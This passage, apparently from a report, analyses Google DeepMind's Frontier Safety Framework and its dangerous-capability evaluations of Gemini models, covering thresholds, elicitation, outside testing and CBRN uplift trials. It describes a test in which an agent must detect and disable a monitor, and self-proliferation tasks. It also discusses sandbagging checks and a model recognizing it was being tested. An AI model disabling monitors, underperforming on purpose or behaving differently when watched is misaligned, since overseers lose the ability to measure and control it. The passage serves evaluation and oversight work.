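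The TCLs restore some of the coverage of less severe harms that the company gave up in version 3.0. The company said it added them to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner," and a model that could help with a smaller chemical attack now gets attention it might have escaped before. Cyberattacks have no such lower tier. A model that made it cheap to attack thousands of poorly defended small businesses would have reached a CCL under version 2.0, but today it would reach one only if the company judged the added harm to be severe.

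So the charge of loosening is partly right. The CBRN threshold probably became harder to reach, while some others became looser in some ways and stricter in others. Outsiders are clearly less able to check the thresholds than before. Expected harm is a better measure than ability, but nobody outside the company can check a rough estimate against an unpublished limit. Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and none got as much as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also lists missing quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of the leading companies' frameworks.

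### Protections that depend on other companies

Google DeepMind's caveat about industry-wide adoption applies specifically to its security recommendations, and the company called this a "collective-action problem" when it announced version 2.0. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four protect them well, a thief will target the fifth. The four have accepted the burdens of tighter security, perhaps including slower research, but the public is hardly any safer. The company makes this point most strongly about Level 4, which it says the whole field must take on.

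The reasoning holds when competing models are equally capable. It is weaker when one company is ahead, because for some months its model may be the only one worth stealing, and strong security at that company would then protect everyone even if no competitor had it. The leading developer therefore has the least excuse to wait for others. Security also helps stop a model from copying itself out of the company, which is useful even if competitors are careless.

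In version 2.0 the company went further and wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols. Read literally, the sentence would have let the company abandon the whole policy if its competitors had none. The company removed it in version 3.0, which was an improvement.

In version 3.0, however, the company gave competitors' conduct more influence over individual decisions. Version 2.0 already allowed it to recommend less security for a model no more capable than other widely available models, if those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 gave weaker security on the other models as an example of a sufficient reason. The company also began to consider competitors' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model that had reached a misuse CCL. Zhu considers this a weakening.

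Stelling and colleagues also worry that standards could fall across the industry when companies measure their risk against one another. Google DeepMind's proposed remedy is common industry standards, which it called for when it announced version 2.0. But it gives other companies little reason to raise their standards if it reserves the right to match those that don't.

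## The 2023 and 2024 research behind the evaluation method

Much of Google DeepMind's testing method goes back to three papers that its researchers published between May 2023 and April 2024. The models they tested are long obsolete, and the company has revised or dropped several of the tests. But the framework still uses many of the papers' ideas and has some of the same weaknesses.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

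A year before the framework appeared, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, divided tests for extreme risks into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as write working ransomware, even if it never does so. Alignment evaluations measure what a model is inclined to do, such as try to avoid being shut down, even if it is too inept to succeed.

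"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), whose authors included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this rule, a model's good behavior does not count in its favor. The Frontier Safety Framework's idea of inherent risk works the same way.

A model's inclinations are harder to test than its capabilities. Its statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognizes a test could also behave well until the test is over. Capability tests can underestimate a model, because developers don't always know how to get its best performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers found that it did much better when it reasoned step by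 step.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyberattack
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, in testing or in use)
- self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running copies of itself or other AI systems)

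The framework has never had a separate threshold for political strategy or long-term planning. The 2023 paper was more specific than the framework about the size of the harm, giving tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of "extreme."

The authors also wanted worrying results to delay or pause training, and they suggested an internal testing team that was independent of the model's builders and reported directly to the organization's leaders. Google DeepMind has only partly followed the second suggestion, because the Frontier Safety staff and Gemini's developers answer to the same executive.

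Google DeepMind announced the paper in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, where it warned that evaluation was "not a panacea," because some risks depend on social and political forces outside the model.

### The first tests on Gemini

Google published its first results in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, and promised a longer paper. That paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, came out in March 2024. It covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings). The CBRN tests were still in development, though the Gemini report included an early set.

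| Area | What the model had to do | How Gemini 1.0 did | What became of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | Win over or mislead volunteers in one-on-one chats | Sometimes succeeded, but results were mixed | Harmful manipulation CCL, added in 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Solve hacking puzzles and spot flaws in code | Ultra solved various entry-level puzzles, and accuracy at spotting flaws was low | Cyber CCL |
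| Self-proliferation | Acquire resources and improve AI models | Was not close to succeeding on most tasks | Autonomy threshold, removed in 2025 |
| Self-reasoning | Notice and change the software around it | Generally failed without hints | Stealth and situational awareness TCL |
| CBRN | Answer 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and over 360 on chemical hazards | Was unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophe | CBRN CCL and TCL |

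Phuong described several of the tasks in the July 2024 talk. In one self-reasoning test, the researchers told an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) to write an angry email containing a swear word. A monitor blocked any swearing in the agent's output, so the agent had to realize the monitor was there and disable it. The self-proliferation tasks included setting up a Bitcoin address, building a product people would pay for, and editing a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations.

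The persuasion studies separately measured several ways the model might try to influence someone: building rapport, manipulating them covertly, keeping up a set of lies, or arguing openly for something against their interests. Phuong led an earlier project, a game in which the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

The hacking puzzles came from three collections of "capture the flag" challenges, which people normally use for training and entertainment. Phuong said the collections had plenty of easy puzzles but lacked very difficult ones. This made the tests better at showing that a model was safe than at showing that it was dangerous. A model that fails beginner puzzles is unlikely to be able to break into a bank, but a model that solves every puzzle may also be unable to. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident in their finding that Gemini 1.0 had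 no strong dangerous capabilities.

That problem was already approaching. Two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20 percent higher on most of the benchmarks and about 10 percent higher on some of the persuasion measures. Phuong concluded that the team needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action. The framework had set the first thresholds two months before the talk. Later sections cover newer tests, including the stealth tests Google DeepMind published in 2025.

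### Estimating success on tasks a model almost never completes

If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its chance of success could still be 5 percent or one in a billion. The difference matters a great deal for a dangerous task, but seeing a one-in-a-thousand success takes about a thousand runs. Phuong and colleagues tried to reduce the number of runs needed by measuring partial progress.

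The testers divided some tasks into milestones. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, meant downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. They started the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and recorded how often it passed. Multiplying these pass rates gives an estimated pass rate for the whole task.

Suppose a task has three steps, which a model passes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task in one run is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. In 100 full runs, only about 10 would reach the third step, so the testers would learn little about it. Starting 100 runs at each step takes roughly the same total effort if the steps are equally long, and in this example it makes the variance of the estimate about seven times smaller.

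If a model fails every attempt at a step, multiplying by that step's zero pass rate would make the whole task look impossible. To avoid this, the researchers began by assuming that every pass rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then updated on the results. After ten failures, the average estimate for a step is 1 in 12. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every step of a four-step task that involved implementing a research paper. The average estimate for the whole task is then about 1 in 20,000, and the researchers' upper bound was just under 1 in 2,700.

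When a model made no progress on a step, the testers had it propose several next actions and ranked them by the likelihood the model assigned to each, highest first. An expert then went down the list and picked the first one that seemed useful. Picking the action in place *i* counted as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action and about 3.6 bits for the third. If the expert picked the first action twice and then the third, the total would be about 5.6 bits, which converts to a success probability of 1 in 48.

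As a last resort, the researchers had a person complete the task and calculated how likely the model was to produce the same actions. They hoped all these measures would show steady progress where a pass-or-fail score showed none, so that they could predict when a model would start to succeed.

### Where the estimates mislead

In the three-step example, the 1 percent figure assumes that there is only one way to do the task. If the model also found a shortcut in 4 percent of runs, such as a ready-made program that does everything, the real success rate would be about 5 percent. A tester who measured only the three planned steps would still estimate 1 percent.

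The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose the model chooses a good approach in half its runs, and with that approach it passes the steps with probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.2. With the bad approach it always fails. If it chooses again whenever the testers start it at a new step, they will measure 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, as before. But in a full run the model keeps the approach it chose, so its real chance of success is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Testers can also overestimate the chance of success if they start the model from a human's tidy solution, which may be easier to build on than the model's own work.

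Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten harmless tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and compared the results with the estimates. When they counted a run as successful only if the model completed every milestone in order, the milestone method worked well, and only one real rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, seven of the ten did. Five of the tasks show how far apart the figures could be:

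| Task | Runs with a correct final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow clues through files | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The expert-help method is flawed because its estimate of a model's chance of success depends partly on how many steps a task has, however easy they are. The method counts 1 bit for each step even if the model's first choice is right every time, and each bit halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, so its estimate can't be higher than 1 in 256, or 0.4 percent.

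These results don't show how far off the Gemini estimates were. Højmark and colleagues mostly used tasks that the models could often complete, whereas Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for tasks with almost no successes. The follow-up study also started later milestones from the model's own earlier work instead of a human solution. But the methods mostly underestimated the models' capabilities, which is a more dangerous error in a safety test than overestimating them.

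A low chance of success per run also doesn't mean a low chance for someone who can keep trying. In the three-step example, a model that has to start over after every failure needs an average of about 160 attempts at individual steps to finish the task, but only 17 if it can save its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the research-paper task that both Gemini models had failed. Based on the record of failures, it concludes with 97.5 percent confidence that the risk is at most 1 percent for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress. Even these limits assume that the model doesn't improve with practice and has no other route to the goal.

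Some later models were good enough at difficult work for testers to compare them directly with people. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on average than human experts at AI research tasks, but its best attempts beat the best expert solutions in two cases.

### What the forecasters expected

Google DeepMind also hired eight superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, who estimated in late 2023 when models would cross dangerous thresholds. Phuong said in the talk that the forecasters generally expected this to happen soon, in 2025 or 2027 for some of the critical capability levels.

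By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL, but its cyber abilities had improved enough for Google to begin a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Later Gemini models reached the CBRN and cyber alert thresholds before the end of the year. The 2025 forecasts therefore look about right for the alert thresholds and probably a little early for the CCLs themselves. A more exact comparison is hard because the forecasts concerned frontier models in general, not just Gemini, and were made before the company published its first CCLs, which it has since revised. It is too early to judge the 2027 forecasts.

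Superforecasters in another tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6 percent. If the eight superforecasters hired by Google DeepMind did predict dates that were too early, that is less dangerous than predicting dates that are too late for a company deciding when to prepare its safeguards.

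### What the company learned from testing Gemini

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, April 2024) described how the company organized its tests. Developers ran some evaluations regularly to improve the model. The company used others, called assurance evaluations, to help decide on a release, with prompts that the developers could not see. The dangerous capability tests were assurance evaluations. According to *Gemini*, a team outside model development ran them and passed only general findings back to the people training the model.

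The secrecy helps keep the scores meaningful. If developers train a model on the test questions, even by accident, it can learn to pass without becoming any safer. Shevlane and colleagues had compared doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during tests. Weidinger and colleagues added that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life," since questions tend to end up in training data. Testers therefore have to keep replacing the questions, which makes it harder to compare models over the years.

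They also found that outside testers were useful but took a lot of resources to support, since the testers needed computing time, engineering help and early access to the model. The researchers wanted more studies with human participants, because a test of the model alone can show that it gives false information, but not whether people believe it.

Their broadest lesson was that everyday and extreme harms call for much the same methods, so the people who study them should not work "in silos." Google's 2026 decision to move the responsibility team out of the laboratory is likely to make such collaboration harder.

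## What triggers an assessment and how it is carried out

Developers train a large AI model once, at great expense, and then refine it in shorter rounds called post-training. Each round produces new saved copies, or checkpoints, which may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so Google DeepMind needs a rule for when to repeat its tests. Under version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company treats model versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new frontier model gets a full critical capability assessment before its first external release. Later versions first get a quicker check, which the company calls a material capability change assessment.

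### When a later version needs a full assessment

The company repeats the full assessment for a later version only if both of these conditions hold:

- The version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better than the last version to get a full assessment.
- The company believes that this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

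Suppose Google DeepMind accepted the risk of an earlier model because it was bad at working out why laboratory experiments had failed. A new version that translates Korean much better might meet the first condition but not the second. A version that has become good at working out why experiments failed would meet both.

Staff look for improvements by considering how developers made the new version, its size, the kinds of media it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous capability tests. The company can use the same check on models below the frontier to see whether any of them needs a full assessment.

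The second condition gives the company more discretion. Google DeepMind stated only the first condition in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it wrote under version 3.0 of the framework. Repeating months of chemistry tests makes little sense if a model has only improved at Korean, but the company may have to judge whether a model has become more dangerous before running the tests that would best show it.

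The whole procedure comes down to five steps:

1. If Google is about to release a new frontier model outside the company for the first time, carry out a full assessment, unless the release qualifies as low-risk.
2. If the model is a later version of one already assessed, check whether it has improved materially. If not, stop.
3. If it has, ask whether the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. If not, stop.
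4. If it could, carry out another full assessment.
5. If a full assessment finds that the model has reached no threshold, treat the risk as acceptable. Otherwise, apply safeguards and review the remaining risk before release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, started at step 2. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that it was based on Gemini 3 Pro, which was three months older, and significantly outperformed it on a range of benchmarks. That met the first condition. The second would probably have held too, although version 3.1 of the framework came out two months later. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattack, so a big enough improvement could have taken its successor past the CCL.

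Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had become better at cyberattack tasks, but Google judged it still below the CCL, and it stayed below the alert thresholds in every other domain. The procedure therefore ended at step 5 with no CCL reached. On the model card, Google mentioned no outside testing of the new version and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more about its methods.

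### Trusted testers and internal use

Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment for a small group of trusted testers only if its reviewers decide that the remaining risk of the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. If Google wanted to lend an unassessed model to 20 security engineers at hospitals, it would have to justify the release by who the engineers are, what they may use the model for, and how closely Google watches their accounts. It couldn't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because nobody would have established that. The framework doesn't limit the number of testers or how long they can keep the model.

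Google also released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group first. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google was giving it to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. A small release isn't necessarily low-risk, because a criminal who took over one defender's account might get the model's help without the usual refusals. A limited release also doesn't mean that Google used the exception, since it can complete the full assessment first.

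Inside Google, a model that has reached a misuse threshold needs adequate protection for its weights, even during development. Its internal use does not require the safeguards that apply to outside users, because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk of misuse by its own employees. For models that have reached the AI research or stealth thresholds, reviewers must approve high-risk internal uses in advance. The periodic risk assessments at the stealth threshold can lead to extra safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

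The full assessment is due before external release, but the framework sets no deadline for one before internal use. A new model could therefore write code for Google's security systems for months before anyone established that it had reached a threshold and that this use needed approval. The company says it runs its risk process at various points during development, which should make this less likely, but it does not commit to completing any particular test before a high-risk internal use begins.

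### How hard the testers try

The number of attempts can decide whether a model appears dangerous. In the cyber tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 75 | 53% |
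| 200 | 87% |

Testers who stopped after 10 attempts would usually record a failure, while a criminal with the same model could keep going.

The company also improved the software around the model, another part of elicitation. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps per attempt than earlier models and had new tools for searching the web and reading long files. The software prompted it to review its strategy before each action and let it retry up to five times after a faulty command. Google DeepMind acknowledged that these changes ruled out a strict comparison with older models, but said it cared more about measuring the newest ones accurately. That is the right priority for a safety test, though some of the apparent progress between models may come from better testing. The company also listed more attempts among the changes, but it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, fewer than the 100 it gave Gemini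 2.5 Pro.

More computing time does not always make a model more capable, so testers can't assume that the most expensive setup is the most dangerous. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode, in which the model does more computation before it answers. On the cyber tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of computing, and it did not appear more capable even with a lot of computing.

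*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues) argues that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. The earlier tests measure what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, and the later ones measure how hard that would be. The paper found that most companies reported only one of the two.

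A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every domain of the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, and staff read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests. In several transcripts, the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment, and in one it wrote that its task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment." They found no sandbagging, which is somewhat reassuring, but they checked only samples, and a model could underperform without writing that it meant to.

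A broken tool or a misleading error message can make a capable model fail, so staff also checked samples of the transcripts for 12 kinds of fault. They used Gemini to speed up the sorting.

### The safety buffer

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google says it relies on a safety buffer between an alert threshold and a CCL. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google can assume that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL.

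Suppose staff could measure a dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with the CCL at 80. If models gain up to 5 points a month and the company tests every three months, a model can gain 15 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. Now suppose weak elicitation makes every model score 10 points below its real level. A model that scores 64 would not trigger the alert, but its real level would be 74, and its successor could reach 89 before the next test. To allow for both problems, the company would need an alert threshold of 55.

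Faster progress also uses up the buffer. If models began gaining 10 points a month, the company would have to lower the alert threshold or test more often, and the framework allows both. Google says it tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. It does not give the interval or its expected rate of progress on the card, so outsiders can't tell whether the buffer is wide enough.

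### Testing an earlier version

Much of the evidence about Gemini 3 Pro came from what Google DeepMind called a "similar earlier version" of the model:

| Tests | Version of Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Full CBRN suite | Earlier version, with limited further testing of the final one |
| Multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry | Several versions, including the final one |
| Cyberattack, manipulation and AI research | Several versions, including the final one |
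| Stealth and situational awareness | Earlier version |
| Tests by outside groups | Earlier version |

Experts may need weeks to probe a model, and developers keep refining it in the meantime. If the experts started over with every checkpoint, they might never finish.

Google DeepMind had three reasons to apply the results to the final model. General capability tests showed no material change between the two versions. Limited CBRN tests on the final version gave no sign that the company needed to repeat the full set. Staff also tested the final version in three other domains, where a large jump in general ability would probably have shown up.

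But a model can improve at one dangerous skill without doing much better on general benchmarks, especially if its last round of training included related material. A short retest can easily miss the improvement. Suppose the earlier version completed a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts and the final version in 3 percent. In a retest of 20 attempts, the final version would have a 54 percent chance of failing every time.

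Two versions of a model can differ widely in capability, so their shared origin is weak evidence that they are equally dangerous. On a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was 1.27 times that of a human reference solution, compared with 1.04 times for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model could consistently pass. Some of the improvement may have come from testing it in Deep Think mode.

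The direct comparisons suggest that the last rounds of training for Gemini 3 Pro changed much less. The inference is therefore reasonable for a model well below a threshold, but riskier for a model near one, where a small improvement could change the decision. Google DeepMind could make its case easier to check by publishing how much later the final version was and how the two versions compared on each benchmark.

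### How outside groups test Gemini

Google DeepMind chooses outside testers for their subject knowledge and experience evaluating models. The testers run structured tests, explore the model more freely, and try to provoke harmful behavior. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company said these testers worked independently and used their own methods. Its staff then compared the outside findings with their own and used both to decide whether the model had reached a CCL. The company reported that the two sets of results were consistent in the CBRN, cyber and AI research domains.

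The company has given more detail about access in the past. In 2024, outside groups had several weeks to test Gemini 1.5 Pro through a chat window and a programming interface. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters but could not examine the model's inner workings. They also met regularly with Google staff, who gave feedback on what to try next. Such advice can save testers from repeating work, but it also gives the company some influence over what they look for.

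Google names some of its outside testers but not others. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it named Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial with an earlier model, but referred to the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro only as "third party evaluator(s)." The AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted by MIT, notes a similar omission in Google's account of outside testing for the Gemini app. A reader of thezvi, a newsletter about AI, complained that nobody could verify whether the Gemini 3 testers were reputable, and argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. There may be good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting people who work on weapons, but without the testers' names, readers can't look up their record or ask them whether Google's summary is fair.

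Google DeepMind took a more open approach in August 2026, when it announced a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its smaller Gemini Flash Lite models with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons (Google DeepMind, 2026). The partners use cryptography to keep the test questions confidential, so that nobody can train later models to do well on them. This protects the questions better than a promise not to look, but it can't ensure that they measure danger well.

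### Testing by governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested earlier generations of Gemini, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with Google DeepMind on pre-release testing and joint research, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. It can also test models with reduced safeguards, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Bowen and colleagues had recommended giving governments this kind of access because it lets testers see what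 a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess the models, Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the government cannot use it to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

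The White House finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the rules covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could keep Britain's AISI from testing new Gemini models early.

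Google voluntarily gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP, and planned to gather testers' feedback before releasing the model widely. But companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. In June, Washington had briefly forced Anthropic, a rival developer, to suspend access to models it had already released. Conner calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Google announced the government's access and the cyber defenders' access together, so it is unclear whether the government got the model first.

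### Before or after release

The timing of outside tests became a public dispute in 2025, after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but it did not answer questions about whether the British or American institute had tested it. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, Google's April 16 model card did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

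In a letter that August, British lawmakers complained about the lack of detail on outside tests and Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes Google's reply that its models undergo safety checks by AISI and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception."

That reply confirmed that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but not when. Google said the checks were part of its "development process," which suggests that they came before release. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages, first as an experimental model and then as a preview, so a test could have come after one release and before another. If PauseAI is right that the two are essentially the same model, a test between them would have come too late to prevent any harm from the first. Google's silence in April could mean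 that the test came late, or that the company preferred not to discuss its testers.

A late test still has some value, because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and can add safeguards or withdraw the model. The evidence of early testing is better for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that outside groups' findings informed its decision about the CCLs, which it made before approving the launch. But because they tested so early, the outside groups worked on a version the public never received.

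## Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

Google DeepMind's evidence on CBRN misuse ranges from exam questions that a computer can mark in minutes to an eight-week laboratory trial involving 153 people. The exam questions are easy to repeat on every new model, but knowing the answers is very different from building a weapon. The trial was much more realistic, but it covered only biology, and newer models had come out by the time the final results appeared. Staff consider all the results together to judge whether they can rule out that a model has reached the CCL.

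### Questions with right answers

Google DeepMind tests its models with multiple-choice questions from outside groups. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it reported using three sets: a virology test from SecureBio, parts of a laboratory biology test called LAB-Bench, and biology and chemistry questions chosen as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Testers ask each question many times and shuffle the options, because a model may answer differently on another try or favor an option because of its position.

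As with the hacking puzzles in the first Gemini tests, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that knows every answer may still be unable to guide anyone through an attack.

Low scores are also becoming rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on all three sets, and Deep Think scored even higher. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The questions can still show differences between models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro improved on LAB-Bench but showed no significant change on the virology test.

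### Questions that experts judge

The model answers open-ended questions, and specialists judge whether each answer is accurate and complete, and whether someone could act on it. An amateur might ask some of the questions, while others are hard even for someone with a PhD and years of experience. The imagined attacker's equipment, resources and goals also vary from question to question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave accurate, detailed answers but did not consistently help with the steps where attackers are most likely to get stuck. Deep Think often gave more detail on the same prompts. The company had no open-ended chemistry questions of its own for either model and left that subject to outside testers, although its CCL had covered chemical weapons since February 2025. It had added such questions by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro that autumn.

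Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail that attackers with low to medium resources would need. The main benefit was saving time, and Google DeepMind judged that too small to add severe expected harm. This judgment is reasonable if attackers would get stuck at the same laboratory step anyway, but less convincing if they could use the saved time to practice that step.

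### Red-teaming against the web

In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get useful help from the model. For Deep Think, the company had eight internal and seven external experts work through every part of an attack by someone with few resources. It then asked them how much time the model would save and how much it would raise the attack's chance of success. The experts thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Their assessment, together with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason the company decided Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold.

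The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which can affect their estimates of added harm more than their views of the model do. Suppose two experts agree that a model would double the chance of success, but one puts the chance without it at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 20. The model adds 0.1 percentage points by the first estimate and 5 by the second, so the second expert would expect 50 times as much added harm. The company did not publish the experts' estimates.

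For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind split each scenario into stages and summarized what an attacker could learn about each stage from the internet alone. Experts then looked for help from the model that went beyond the summary. A shared baseline makes their judgments easier to compare, but the result depends on who writes the summary. A specialist might include information that an amateur would never find, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

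The experts found minimal uplift in all four domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time by bringing public information together. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was on the web.

In their own exercises on chemical and biological threats, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. One reason may be that trained users can reject bad advice that amateurs would follow. In interim results from outside testing of Deep Think, some of the model's errors took expert knowledge to spot. This matters because the CCL is defined by an attacker's resources, and an attacker with very little money, such as a malicious graduate student, may have a lot of training.

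On radiological and nuclear threats, the outside testers rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for misuse as "moderate," the second-lowest of four grades, but did not find its answers complete or actionable enough to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind called this consistent with its own tests, in which its red team found "minimal" uplift. Both descriptions could be right, since a model can give dangerous information that is also easy to find online. Without the outside testers' report, readers can't tell whether this explains the difference between the two findings.

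### How the findings have changed

| Model | Main CBRN finding | Result against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Accurate and detailed, but no consistent help with the hardest steps | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Accurate and sometimes actionable, but too little novelty or detail | Below the alert threshold |
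| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Highly accurate and actionable, but too little novelty or detail at critical stages | Below the alert threshold |

Google DeepMind rewrote its thresholds between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so the table does not show that the newer model was less capable. In October 2026, it assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both the new TCL for CBRN and the CCL. It also checked whether the model recognized the tests or underperformed on purpose, and outside groups tested the model independently.

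### A trial in a real laboratory

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practicing and find hard to put into words. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI could help beginners with such work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, was one of its funders. Only preliminary results were available to Google DeepMind when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro that November. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the final results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

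The 153 volunteers had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Gemini 2.5 series. These models all ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. For the other group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results.

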